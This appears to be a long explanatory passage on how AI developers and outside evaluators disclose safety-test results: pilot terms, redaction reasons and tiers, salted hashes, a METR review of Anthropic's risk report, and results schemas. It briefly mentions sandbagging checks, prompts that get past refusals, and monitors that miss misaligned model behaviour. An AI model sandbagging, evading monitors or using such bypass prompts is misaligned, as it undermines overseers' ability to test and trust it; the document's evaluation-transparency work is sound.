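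Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models, so a report that mentions no misconduct by those models isn't evidence that Transluce found none. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them.

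Apollo's pilot is longer, with six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a clear improvement on contracts whose terms are confidential. Apollo may need that right, because EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. A developer that summarises the report should distinguish an inconclusive result from a finding of no problems.

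Both pilots are also shorter than what GovAI recommends, which is continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

### What the developer did with the findings

An outside evaluation can be independent and thorough and still change nothing. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines whether evaluations have an effect, using public evidence of how companies responded to them. Such evidence can understate the effect, since a company may fix a fault without announcing it, or overstate it, since a company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned.

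Developers could make such research much easier by publishing their response to each finding. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss, recording which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. For a safety fault, the response should also state whether anyone retested the model after the fix.

A short label for how deeply an evaluator examined a system would also help readers. Brundage and colleagues (2026) at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supplies. They propose four *AI Assurance Levels*. AAL-1, the lowest, covers time-limited audits of a system. At AAL-4, auditors verify continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

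The level describes the strength of the audit, not the safety of the model, so two audits that find no problems can have very different levels. A two-week test of one risk could reach AAL-1 at best. The main danger is that a marketing department will present "AAL-1" as a safety certificate. A developer that uses the label should state the audit's scope and terms beside it.

### A disclosure for a two-week outside test

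With the terms included, the developer of the medical model could replace its one sentence with this paragraph about an invented evaluator:

> Harbour Biosecurity, a non-profit, tested the 3 March snapshot of our model from 9 to 20 March. Two virologists and two engineers spent 35 working days on it. We chose Harbour and engaged no other evaluator for biological risk. We paid $90,000 in advance, whatever the result. One of the engineers worked for us until 2024. Nobody on the team is discussing a job with us or a competitor, and neither they nor their close families hold shares in an AI company. Harbour chose the tests, and we have not seen the questions. It used the public version and a version trained not to refuse, and read the reasoning traces of both. It also requested our internal monitoring records, which we declined to provide. On 400 questions about failed experiments, the version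 without refusals scored 52% (95% confidence interval 47% to 57%). Harbour had decided in advance that it would rule out expert-level help with such problems if the score was below 60%. Doubling the token limit raised the score by less than one point, and Harbour found no sign of sandbagging in the traces. The result does not cover attackers who retrain the model, projects that last several days, or our internal use of earlier versions. It no longer applies if we retrain the model or give it new tools. We saw the report a week before publication and could correct facts and request redactions of trade secrets, but could not block it. We requested no redactions. Harbour withheld its example questions for security and states that this does not affect its conclusion. Its full report is on its own website, with an address for corrections.

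## Reporting evaluation methods without revealing hazardous details

Harbour Biosecurity withheld its example questions "for security". The answers might help someone make a weapon, or Harbour might only want to keep the questions out of later models' training data. If the answers are dangerous, Harbour should show them only to vetted experts. If it is only protecting the test, it can publish the questions when it stops using them. Most reports on safety tests have similar gaps, but readers can still judge the result if the evaluator explains each gap and fills it with something harmless and informative.

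### Four reasons for withholding a detail

An *information hazard* is a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could misuse it. A related risk, the *attention hazard*, arises when a report points people towards facts that are already public. A weakness in a model is also dangerous, but only until the developer fixes it. Two other reasons for withholding details are unrelated to misuse, as evaluators hide test items to prevent contamination and companies hide methods from competitors.

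| Reason | Example from a biology test | Who should not see it | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information hazard | A question whose answer is a step towards a weapon | Anyone who might misuse it | Rarely, since the facts stay true |
| Unfixed weakness | A prompt that gets past the model's refusals | Anyone who can't help to fix it or limit the damage | When the developer has fixed it |
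| Contamination | A harmless question about a failed experiment | Anyone who trains models, including the developer | When the evaluator retires the test |
| Commercial secrecy | The developer's training method | Competitors | When the method is widely known or obsolete |

The developer should be the first to hear about a weakness in its model, but it should not see test questions that an evaluator wants to reuse. If the evaluator marks both as "confidential", readers can't tell which restriction applies or when it will end.

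The reason for withholding details also affects how sceptical readers should be. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might make such redactions to protect its lead, or because it thinks faster AI development everywhere is dangerous. Readers who suspect the commercial motive will want someone to check that each redaction was necessary, while those who accept the safety motive will ask whether the government has seen the evidence.

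Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had distinguished information that could help malicious actors from information that is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. A developer could label each redaction with one of these two reasons with almost no effort.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, published by ISED, gives evaluators three grounds for withholding information: dangerous test data, insights from attacks on a model, and contamination. Commercial secrecy is not one of them. Developers have legitimate trade secrets, which the EU and California both let them protect in public documents, but they shouldn't present withholding a trade secret as a safety measure.

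Sometimes the label on a redaction reveals too much. "Unfixed weakness in the image filter", for example, would invite attacks on the filter. The public version can then use a label that combines two reasons, such as "information hazard or unfixed weakness", which still rules out commercial secrecy as the motive. The evaluator can give the precise reason to whoever checks the redaction.

### Three reporting tiers

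A *reporting tier* defines the audience to which a detail may be released. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers. For eight of the 18 kinds, the tier may depend on the results.

| Tier | Audience | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; field of biology; general methods; full methods for public benchmarks; participants' expertise; models tested†; example tasks†; method of analysis†; main findings†; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
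| 2 | Trusted experts, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models†; detailed methods; detailed analysis†; ways of enhancing the model† |
| 3 | Only those who must act, such as the developer or a security agency | Specific weaknesses†; training data; private datasets |

Even for a private benchmark, the Forum wants Tier 1, the public tier, to include the model's accuracy, the human baseline, the level of risk with and without safeguards, and one example question with any hazardous part removed.

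The Forum describes the tiers as its member companies' preliminary thinking after discussions with experts. Under its precautionary approach, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this creates no hazard. The Canadian institute starts from maximum transparency and asks for a reason to withhold. Under either approach, a weapon recipe would be withheld and a sample size published. The approaches differ on details that may or may not be hazardous, because the Forum's rule requires whoever wants to publish to show that it is safe. The Canadian default seems better for most fields of an evaluation disclosure, such as metrics and item counts, and the Forum's for anything close to a laboratory procedure.

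The experts disagreed most about disclosing elicitation, the methods used to enhance a model. Many wanted these details to be public, but there was too little consensus to put them in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as the use of tools. This is too little detail, given how much elicitation can change a score. It also conflicts with STREAM, which requires a description of prompts, sampling, tools and scaffold.

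The Forum's brief would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies among trusted experts or entirely private. This goes too far as a general rule. Readers can't interpret such a study without knowing what the control group could use, and learning that the group had a search engine doesn't help an attacker.

The Forum also gives two answers on whether to name a model with a serious weakness. It recommends naming any model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere recommends not naming a model if the results show a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Waiting to name the model makes sense if it runs on the developer's own servers, because only the developer can repair it. With an open-weight model, people keep the copies they have downloaded, so the wait might never end, and the evaluator needs to set a date for reconsidering whether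 to name it.

Canada's guidance also has three audiences: the public, trusted actors such as governments, and the system's developers or owners. Developers and owners may need detailed findings about the system's weaknesses in order to fix them, but a developer still shouldn't get the private test questions, which a government institute might hold. It is therefore safer to assign each detail to named recipients than to assume that everyone in a narrow tier may see everything in the wider ones.

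### From the full record to a public version

An evaluator can turn a complete internal record into a public one in five steps:

1. List every detail that the disclosure would contain if nothing were sensitive.
2. Name the reason for withholding each sensitive detail, and choose the widest audience that the reason allows. A detail with no such reason is public.
3. Replace whatever the public can't see with a safe substitute.
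4. Ask an independent party to examine the withheld details and publish an attestation.
5. Set a date for reviewing each redaction.

Here is the result for Harbour's test. Suppose that Harbour also found a prompt that gets past the public model's refusals.

| Detail | Reason | Who may see it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 questions and answers | Information hazard for some, contamination for all | Vetted biologists at a government institute | Number, format, authors' qualifications, checks, difficulty, one redacted example |
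| Full threat model | Information hazard | The same biologists | Type of attacker and the ability that would help them |
| The prompt that defeats refusals | Unfixed weakness | The developer and the responsible agency | A general description, after the fix |
| How the developer removed the refusals for testing | Commercial secrecy | Harbour, under a confidentiality agreement | Type of training and hours of work |
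| Score, uncertainty and limits | None | Everyone | The full details |

Evaluators should choose a substitute for a withheld detail by considering what readers would have used the detail for. Most readers want an example question so they can judge the test's difficulty and relevance. McCaslin and colleagues show how a redacted question can still serve that purpose. Their invented example keeps the outline of a long technical task but blacks out the organism, the trait and the procedure. Notes give the approximate length of each missing passage (about 600 words for the procedure), place the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty, and describe its level of detail as typical of the test. Readers can therefore tell that the test requires a long, specific answer and that the example isn't unusually easy.

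A synthetic example is safer still. Harbour could write a new question in the same format about a harmless subject. For example, a student's culture of baker's yeast stops growing on the second day, and the model has to choose the most useful of five checks. Harbour should state that the question is not from the test. It should also try the question on a few students, because a harmless question can easily turn out simpler than the real test questions.

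Substitutes for withheld details can reveal those details when readers combine them. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to analyse what readers could infer from the details they share. For example, the developer's own 500-question test, on which the model got 280 answers right, might cover ten topics with 50 questions each. If the developer publishes the total and nine topic scores, which add up to 235, but blacks out the tenth, anyone can subtract 235 from 280 and learn that the model got 45 out of 50, or 90%, on the topic the developer considered too sensitive to report.

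A substitute can also be accurate but misleading. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and internal versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described AI's effect on the speed of its research as significant but short of a doubling. The internal version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Someone who read only the public version could have imagined a factor of 1.3. When a result is close to a threshold, the public version should make that clear, even if the exact figure has to stay private.

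### Attestations and review dates

An *attestation* is a published statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen withheld details and gives its conclusions. Under STREAM, a developer with an attestation doesn't lose marks for omitting those details. To qualify, the developer must confirm in its report that it gave that specific information to an independent party, such as an AI security institute. McCaslin and colleagues allow this for any detail whose release the developer reasonably believes would be against the public interest, even if the standard doesn't flag it as sensitive.

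The rule leaves open how much the attestation has to establish. An outside expert could write any of these sentences about a redacted section:

- "We have read it."
- "The public summary describes it accurately."
- "Nothing in it would change the report's conclusion."

Readers can learn only from the last sentence whether they can rely on the conclusion without seeing the evidence. A developer should ask the expert for that sentence, and an expert who can't write it should be free to explain why.

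Several METR publications are usable templates for disclosing what was withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states in one sentence that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) lists public and non-public evidence under separate headings, so readers can see how much of the argument they can check. For the November study of research speed, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. METR also included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

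Even a good attestation requires readers to trust someone else's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders will have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they shouldn't also have to trust its answers to hard scientific questions. Published evidence lets other companies copy a method that works, and it lets scientists who have less to gain from rapid development contribute. It also lets people judge the evaluator, since an overly friendly evaluator is hard to spot if it publishes only a verdict.

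Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's own report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code. Attestations are therefore best reserved for details that have no adequate public substitute. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and evidence of that kind benefits most from a second reader.

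Each redaction also needs a review date, which depends on the reason for the redaction. The Forum suggests that information about a weakness could go to a wider audience once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. An evaluator can release test items withheld to prevent contamination when it retires the test. An information hazard may never end, so its review date is only a time to reconsider. By then the detail may have appeared in a textbook, making the redaction pointless, or better models may have made the detail more dangerous. A complete entry in the public report could read: "Topic scores withheld; information hazard; seen by the national AI security institute, which agrees with our conclusion; next review 1 March 2027."

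### What a redaction gives away

Readers can learn something from the fact that a developer redacted a result. Suppose that 10% of a developer's tests reveal a dangerous capability. The developer redacts the details in 90% of the dangerous cases and, out of caution, in 20% of the harmless ones. When a reader sees a redaction, the probability that the test found something dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 33%

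The redaction has more than tripled the probability. A report without redactions lowers it to 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%.

A redaction can reveal that the developer found a danger, which matters little if the developer publishes the overall risk level anyway. It matters more when the redaction shows where the danger is. If a report covers ten topics and redacts only one, an attacker knows which topic to explore.

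The remedy is for the developer to decide which categories of results to withhold before anyone knows the results. For example, it might announce that it never publishes scores by topic for virology tests. It then redacts those scores whether they are dangerous or harmless, so a redaction leaves the probability of danger at 10%. Such a rule also prevents a developer from inventing a safety reason to withhold a result that turns out to be embarrassing.

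The fixed rule hides more harmless information than the original policy. Over 100 tests, the original policy would lead to 27 redactions, 9 in dangerous cases and 18 in harmless ones. The fixed rule would lead to 100, so readers would lose the details of 72 more harmless tests. Narrow categories reduce this loss. For instance, the rule could cover scores by topic but leave the overall score, the baseline and the elicitation public.

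The Forum's tiers instead depend on the results. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum expects that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want greater openness for an *inability claim*, which states that a model lacks a capability. Both practices are sensible. Readers need evidence to check a claim of safety, and a description of what a model can't do is of little use to an attacker. Together, however, they let readers take secrecy as a sign that the result was dangerous rather than harmless, as in the calculation above.

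Fixed categories should be the default, but an evaluator may find a weakness that nobody anticipated, and publishing it just because no rule forbids it would be reckless. A standard delay deals with most such cases. If a developer always publishes the section on attacks 90 days after the rest of the report, whether or not the attacks succeeded, its absence on release day doesn't reveal whether they did. For anything more urgent or lasting, the developer can make an exception and have an independent party confirm that the stated reason is real.

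### Committing to a private test set

Contamination is the easiest of the four problems to manage. As a precaution, evaluators commonly put a *canary string*, a unique piece of text, in a published test. Developers can use it to filter the test out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the test. The Canadian institute doesn't consider such methods sufficient, because it is hard to keep any public text out of training data. It recommends a holdout set for every benchmark, like the one SecureBio keeps.

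The proportion of questions to hold back is still in dispute. The institute thinks it has to be large, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. A larger private part also makes it easier to tell whether a gap in scores is due to chance. Suppose a model scores 84% on the public part of a 1,200-question test and 78% on the private part. If the private part has 100 questions, the 95% interval for the six-point difference runs from about −2 to +14, so the gap could be chance. If the evaluator splits the test evenly, the interval runs from about +2 to +10, which is decent evidence that the public part is contaminated or easier.

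Readers have to take a private test on trust, and the evaluator could change it after seeing the results. A *salted hash* removes the second worry. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. The function is designed to make it infeasible to find a second file with the same fingerprint or to work back from the fingerprint to the file. A *salt* is a long random string that the evaluator adds to the file before hashing it.

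Harbour could use one as follows:

1. On 6 March, it puts its 400 questions and the answer key in one file and stops editing.
2. Its computer generates a random salt of 256 bits.
3. It joins the salt to the file and calculates the hash, which in this invented example begins with 9f3a.
4. On 8 March, the day before testing starts, it publishes all 64 characters through a public time-stamping service, where it can't alter them later. It keeps the file and the salt secret.
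5. It runs the test. The model gets 208 of the 400 questions right, or 52%.
6. In April, it gives the file, the salt and the model's answers to a government institute, which repeats the calculation. If all 64 characters match, this is the file from March.
7. The institute marks the answers against the key and also gets 208.

Suppose Harbour had wanted a lower score and quietly removed 50 questions the model answered correctly. The result would have been 158 out of 350, or 45%, but the hash of the shorter file would not have matched.

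The salt prevents guessing. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. Without a salt, anyone could hash them all in seconds and find the match. With one, they would also have to guess the salt itself, which is infeasible because it has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A complete file of questions is harder to guess than a short key, but without a salt, someone with a leaked copy could still confirm that it is genuine.

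Harbour can also hash each question separately with its own salt, so a checker needs to see only a few. If Harbour had replaced 40 of the 400 questions, a random sample of 20 would include at least one replacement about 88% of the time.

A matching hash proves that the file existed by 8 March and hasn't changed since. It doesn't prove that the questions are good, that the developer had never seen them, or that the answers came from the right model. An evaluator could also publish hashes for five different tests and later reveal only the one with the most convenient result. To rule this out, the evaluator should number its hashes in a public list and state the purpose of each in advance. A developer can use the same method to prove that it wrote its redaction rules before the results came in.

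### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

In the hash example, the institute still has to see the questions, and someone has to run the model on them. *Secure hardware* can keep both the model and the questions private. It is a processor with a sealed area where a program can work on data that the machine's owner can't read. The developer encrypts its model and sends it to the sealed area, and Harbour does the same with its questions. A test program that both sides have inspected runs inside and releases only the score. The chip also signs a record of which program ran and the hashes of the files it used.

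The record shows that this program, model and set of questions produced this score, if the hardware is sound. Everyone has to trust the manufacturer for that, and researchers have repeatedly breached the security of commercial designs. If the program releases only the score, nobody can read the answers to look for refusals, faulty questions or signs of sandbagging. The two sides should therefore agree beforehand on what else it may release, such as the number of refusals.

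A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. In a classic illustration, Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one ball is red and another is green. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, Ana could only guess and would be right half the time, so twenty correct answers in a row would happen by luck about once in a million attempts. After that many correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

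A zero-knowledge proof could show, for example, that a model matching one published hash correctly answered 208 questions from a set matching another. Software generates the proof, and anyone can check it without seeing the model or the questions. Nobody has to trust a chip maker, but generating the proof usually takes far more computation than running the test, which is a serious obstacle for large models. In the simplest arrangement, whoever generates the proof needs both the model and the questions, so the method suits a developer's private test of its own model better than an outside test whose questions the developer mustn't see.

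| Aid | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash | The file hasn't changed since the hash appeared | Whether the score is right, and whether the model trained on the questions |
| Secure hardware | A known program got this score from particular files, if the chip is sound | Whether the program got the best out of the model, and whether customers use the same model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The same, without trust in a chip | The same, and the cost may be prohibitive |

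None of these aids can show that a test is relevant to a real threat. To judge its relevance, readers still need a description of the test or the opinion of an expert who has seen it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, and gave METR the internal version. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

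The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the redacted version would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and would have kept that view if METR had written only that it had seen the withheld material. METR's statement was useful because it disclosed that this material made the monitoring look weaker.

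Readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is. There can be good reasons to keep such examples private, since describing what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But a developer can still publish how many examples there were, what share the monitors caught and how serious the ones they missed were. It can also set a date for releasing the details, because it can fix the gap in monitoring.

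The terms of the review were not ideal. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic redacted nothing. In response to its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method, but they kept their conclusions. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic let such criticism through.

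METR had much better access for its November work, but the public got less of the key evidence. That work produced both the study of research speed and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator with more access usually has more confidential information to leave out, which makes its table of what it couldn't discuss one of the most useful parts of the report.

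### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The announcement reports the result of a capability evaluation but includes almost none of the usual fields.

| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms have them |
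| They are not an immediate threat to the public | How the researchers found them |
| They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics | The exact dates of discovery |
| Both companies will switch to those standards in the first half of 2027 | Which models they tested, and how much people helped |

The companies first reported the weaknesses to the US government, which had to act on them, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public then got advice to switch to the new standards instead of the details. That advice is still useful because following it doesn't require knowing which algorithm is weak. The companies kept the details secret because the weaknesses are unfixed, and no single company can fix them, since everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them.

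The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, after a briefing by the US, considered the discovery new and valid. The agency also confirmed that the weaknesses concern algorithms now in use, and it too saw no immediate threat. This is strong confirmation of what matters most to the public, because the agency has the expertise to recognise a false alarm. But it doesn't cover the models, so readers who want to know whether an AI system found the weaknesses almost alone, or helped experts who were already close, have only the companies' brief account.

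According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), stated on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA described "a significant threat" to the systems that keep sensitive information safe. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. But when readers can't examine the evidence, the people who vouch for it should agree on how severe the danger is and how soon it could arrive.

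The announcement also shows how hard it is to disclose a little without revealing more, because ruling out some algorithms makes the others more likely to be affected. If a reader thinks that one of four families of algorithms is affected, with each equally likely, and public statements rule out two of them, the probability for each of the others rises from 25% to 50%. The companies said the post-quantum standards were not affected, and Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that at least partly ruled out RSA. The Rupture Brief notes that the statement doesn't mention elliptic-curve mathematics, on which Bitcoin's signatures rely. The omission doesn't show that this mathematics is affected, but people who depend on it have to plan without knowing whether it is.

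This matters to evaluators because many compact zero-knowledge proofs also rely on elliptic curves. Hash functions look safer, since one of the post-quantum standards the companies cleared is built on them. An evaluator that needs to protect a private test set this winter can reasonably use a salted hash, but should be more cautious about a proof system based on elliptic curves.

The companies gave no date for releasing more. Their own switch in the first half of 2027 would be a natural time for a first review. They could then at least publish which models they tested, how many attempts the models needed and how much people contributed, if the government agrees that this wouldn't help an attacker. They may have to withhold the names of the algorithms until slower organisations have also switched.

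## Publishing, updating and correcting the record

Once a developer has decided what to withhold, it has to publish the rest where people and software can find it, and keep it correct. Most developers use a PDF or a web page. Either works for explaining a release decision, but anyone comparing forty models has to copy every score by hand, along with whatever test conditions each developer mentions.

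A score can mislead even when it is copied accurately. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early open model with two published scores on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, it took a lengthy investigation to trace the gap to different harnesses. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company whose website, the Hub, hosts models and datasets, carried out the investigation.

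Metric names can also be ambiguous. *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For the model Llama-2-7B, the same calculation gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and a paper may report either figure simply as "perplexity".

A machine-readable record gives each of these facts its own named field. Software can then collect thousands of records and compare only those with the same harness and metric.

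### The Every Eval Ever schema

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities and companies, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. The project includes a *schema* (a list of fields with rules for filling them in), software that converts existing results, and a public database.

Each run has a summary record with one or more scores for one model. An optional second file has one line per test item, with the question, the model's answer and the mark. Only a few fields are mandatory, so contributors can add old results with incomplete details. If they don't know a setting such as the temperature, they leave it out, and readers can see that it is missing.

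The field for the evaluator's relationship to the model has three main values: `first_party` for the developer, `third_party` for an independent tester, and `self` for people who upload their own results. A developer that uploads its own test fits both `first_party` and `self`, an ambiguity that EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* (July 2026) lists among the schema's open problems. The developer should choose `first_party`, because it shows that the tester had a stake in the result. None of the values covers payment or editorial control, so an outside evaluator has to link to an account of the terms it worked under.

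Converters exist for three common harnesses: Inspect, Stanford's HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness. They write the records from a harness's logs, so they can't recover what the tester never logged. The LM Evaluation Harness, for example, produces item-level files only if the tester has switched on sample logging. The converter for this harness also enters a zero for any item without a numerical mark, so a missing mark looks like a wrong answer. Before publishing, the developer should check that the item-level marks add up to the summary score.

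By May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results. Contributors copied most of them from elsewhere, and 71% came through alphaXiv, a site for reading research papers. As a result, over 98% of the results don't identify the service that ran the model. The count of 22,235 models is probably too high, because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate entries. The database is useful for finding a score, but a developer's own record will usually contain more of the information needed to interpret it.

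### A record for the medical test

Here is a shortened record for the invented 84%:

| Field | Entry | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|
| `schema_version` | 0.2.2 | Which edition of the schema applies |
| `evaluation_id` | medbench/ourlab/med-0303/1772755200 | Benchmark, developer, model, and the time someone created the record, in seconds since 1970 |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | 5 March 2026 | When the test ran |
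| `source_type` | evaluation_run | The score comes from a test log, not from a paper |
| `evaluator_relationship` | first_party | The developer tested its own model |
| `eval_library` | Inspect, with its version | The harness |
| `model_info` | Snapshot of 3 March, through the developer's public interface | Which model answered, and how the tester reached it |
| `source_data` | Medical benchmark, version 2.1 | Where the questions came from |
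| `metric_config` | Exact match, from 0 to 1, higher is better | How to read the score |
| `score_details` | 0.84, standard error 0.011, 1,200 items | The result and its uncertainty |
| `generation_config` | Temperature 1.0, at most 8,000 tokens | The settings that affect the answers |
| `additional_details` | English; no worked examples; medium reasoning effort; no filters | Conditions without a field of their own |
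| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Link to a file of 1,200 rows, with its hash | Where the item-level results are, and whether anyone has changed them |

Developers have to record the language of the test and the state of the safeguards in `additional_details`, where each developer can word them differently. Software can't reliably compare these entries, so people still need the coverage table and the written disclosure. Support for tests with images is also partial.

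Secret questions don't fit the item-level file, because every row must include the input. Publishing only the schema's hash of each item could still reveal the correct answers, because the hash combines the question with its answer and has no salt. Anyone who has a four-option question can try all four answers and see which one matches the hash. A developer with a private test should publish the summary record and a plain list of item numbers marked right or wrong.

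### What item-level records reveal

Batzner and colleagues tested the value of item-level records by running three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing each score with the official one. They matched items by content rather than item number, which worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

All three failures came from a test of whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but no questions in common. An update to a data-handling library had changed the order of the rows, so the same random seed selected different pairs. Anyone who matched the questions by number would have compared unrelated questions without noticing.

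The official record listed a score of zero for the model Pythia on a reasoning test. Pythia's replies began with a line break, which the evaluation harness treated as a signal to stop, so it scored empty text. A summary score alone would have made the model look incapable.

Some disagreement between runs is harmless. On a test of factual knowledge, the old and new marks agreed about 92% of the time, but the settings made the answers partly random. If a model has a 4% chance of getting each item right, two sound runs will agree on about 92% of the marks (0.04² + 0.96²). Batzner and colleagues could see from the item-level records where the runs differed, but they needed HELM's own logs and old software versions to find out why.

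### Scores on Hugging Face model pages

In February 2026, Hugging Face also introduced its own way of storing results, called Community Evals. The feature is still in development. A model's *repository*, the folder with its weights and model card, can contain a file of scores. The site shows these scores on the model's page and on the matching benchmark's leaderboard.

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* requires a results file to include only the benchmark, the task and the score. The date, dataset version, source link and a note about the setup are optional. Without them, readers can't tell when or how the score was measured, so the source link matters most. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that writes these files and links each score to its full record. The converter handles four benchmarks so far and flags a conflict if the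 model's repository already has a different score.

Three groups can change what a visitor sees:

- Anyone can propose a score for any model through a *pull request*, a suggested change to the repository. The score appears immediately with a "community" label.
- The model's developer can close the request, which removes the score.
- The benchmark's maintainers can hide a model from their leaderboard, for instance if they dispute its results. The model's own page then stops showing its results on that benchmark.

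The developer's right to remove a score is a weakness. If an outside tester gets 71% where the developer reported 84%, the developer can close the request and leave only its own figure on the page. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking* (2026) notes that the site keeps a history of changes to these files and lets people discuss scores in the request's thread, but few buyers will check either. Outside testers should therefore also add their results to a database that the developer doesn't control.

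The label "verified" also has more than one meaning. On Hugging Face, it means the test ran on the company's own computing service with Inspect. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* offers a similar mark to any organisation that submits results through its official account. This mark confirms only who submitted the results, so a developer could get it for a test it ran badly.

### Where to publish

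For an open-weight model, the disclosure belongs in the repository with the weights, because people download the model there. The developer can put the written account in the model card and the scores in the results file, with source links to the full records.

Many models available only through an API, the programming interface on the developer's servers, have no Hugging Face repository where scores could be attached. Their developers should publish the disclosure on their own websites, where California already requires the transparency report. The documentation page where customers choose a model identifier should link to the disclosure for that identifier. Developers can also submit the records to Every Eval Ever, which accepts models under their API names.

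Each version of the disclosure needs a date and a permanent address. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* recommends a stable, dated source for every number. If the developer replaces a PDF at the same address, anyone who cited the old score will appear to have misquoted it.

### When to reissue the disclosure

| Event | What the developer publishes | What happens to the old result |
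|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | New scores, and a list of the tests it did not repeat | It stays under the old snapshot's name |
| Changed safeguards | New results for refusals, over-refusals and jailbreaks | It stays, with the date on which those safeguards ended |
| Corrected benchmark | A score on the new version | It stays, labelled with the old version |
| Late outside result | A link, a summary and the developer's response | The developer's own score stays beside it |

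A new snapshot doesn't always need a full new document. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 with an addendum, the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which supplements the longer card for Claude 4. Readers of an addendum need to know which earlier results the developer measured again and which it assumes still hold.

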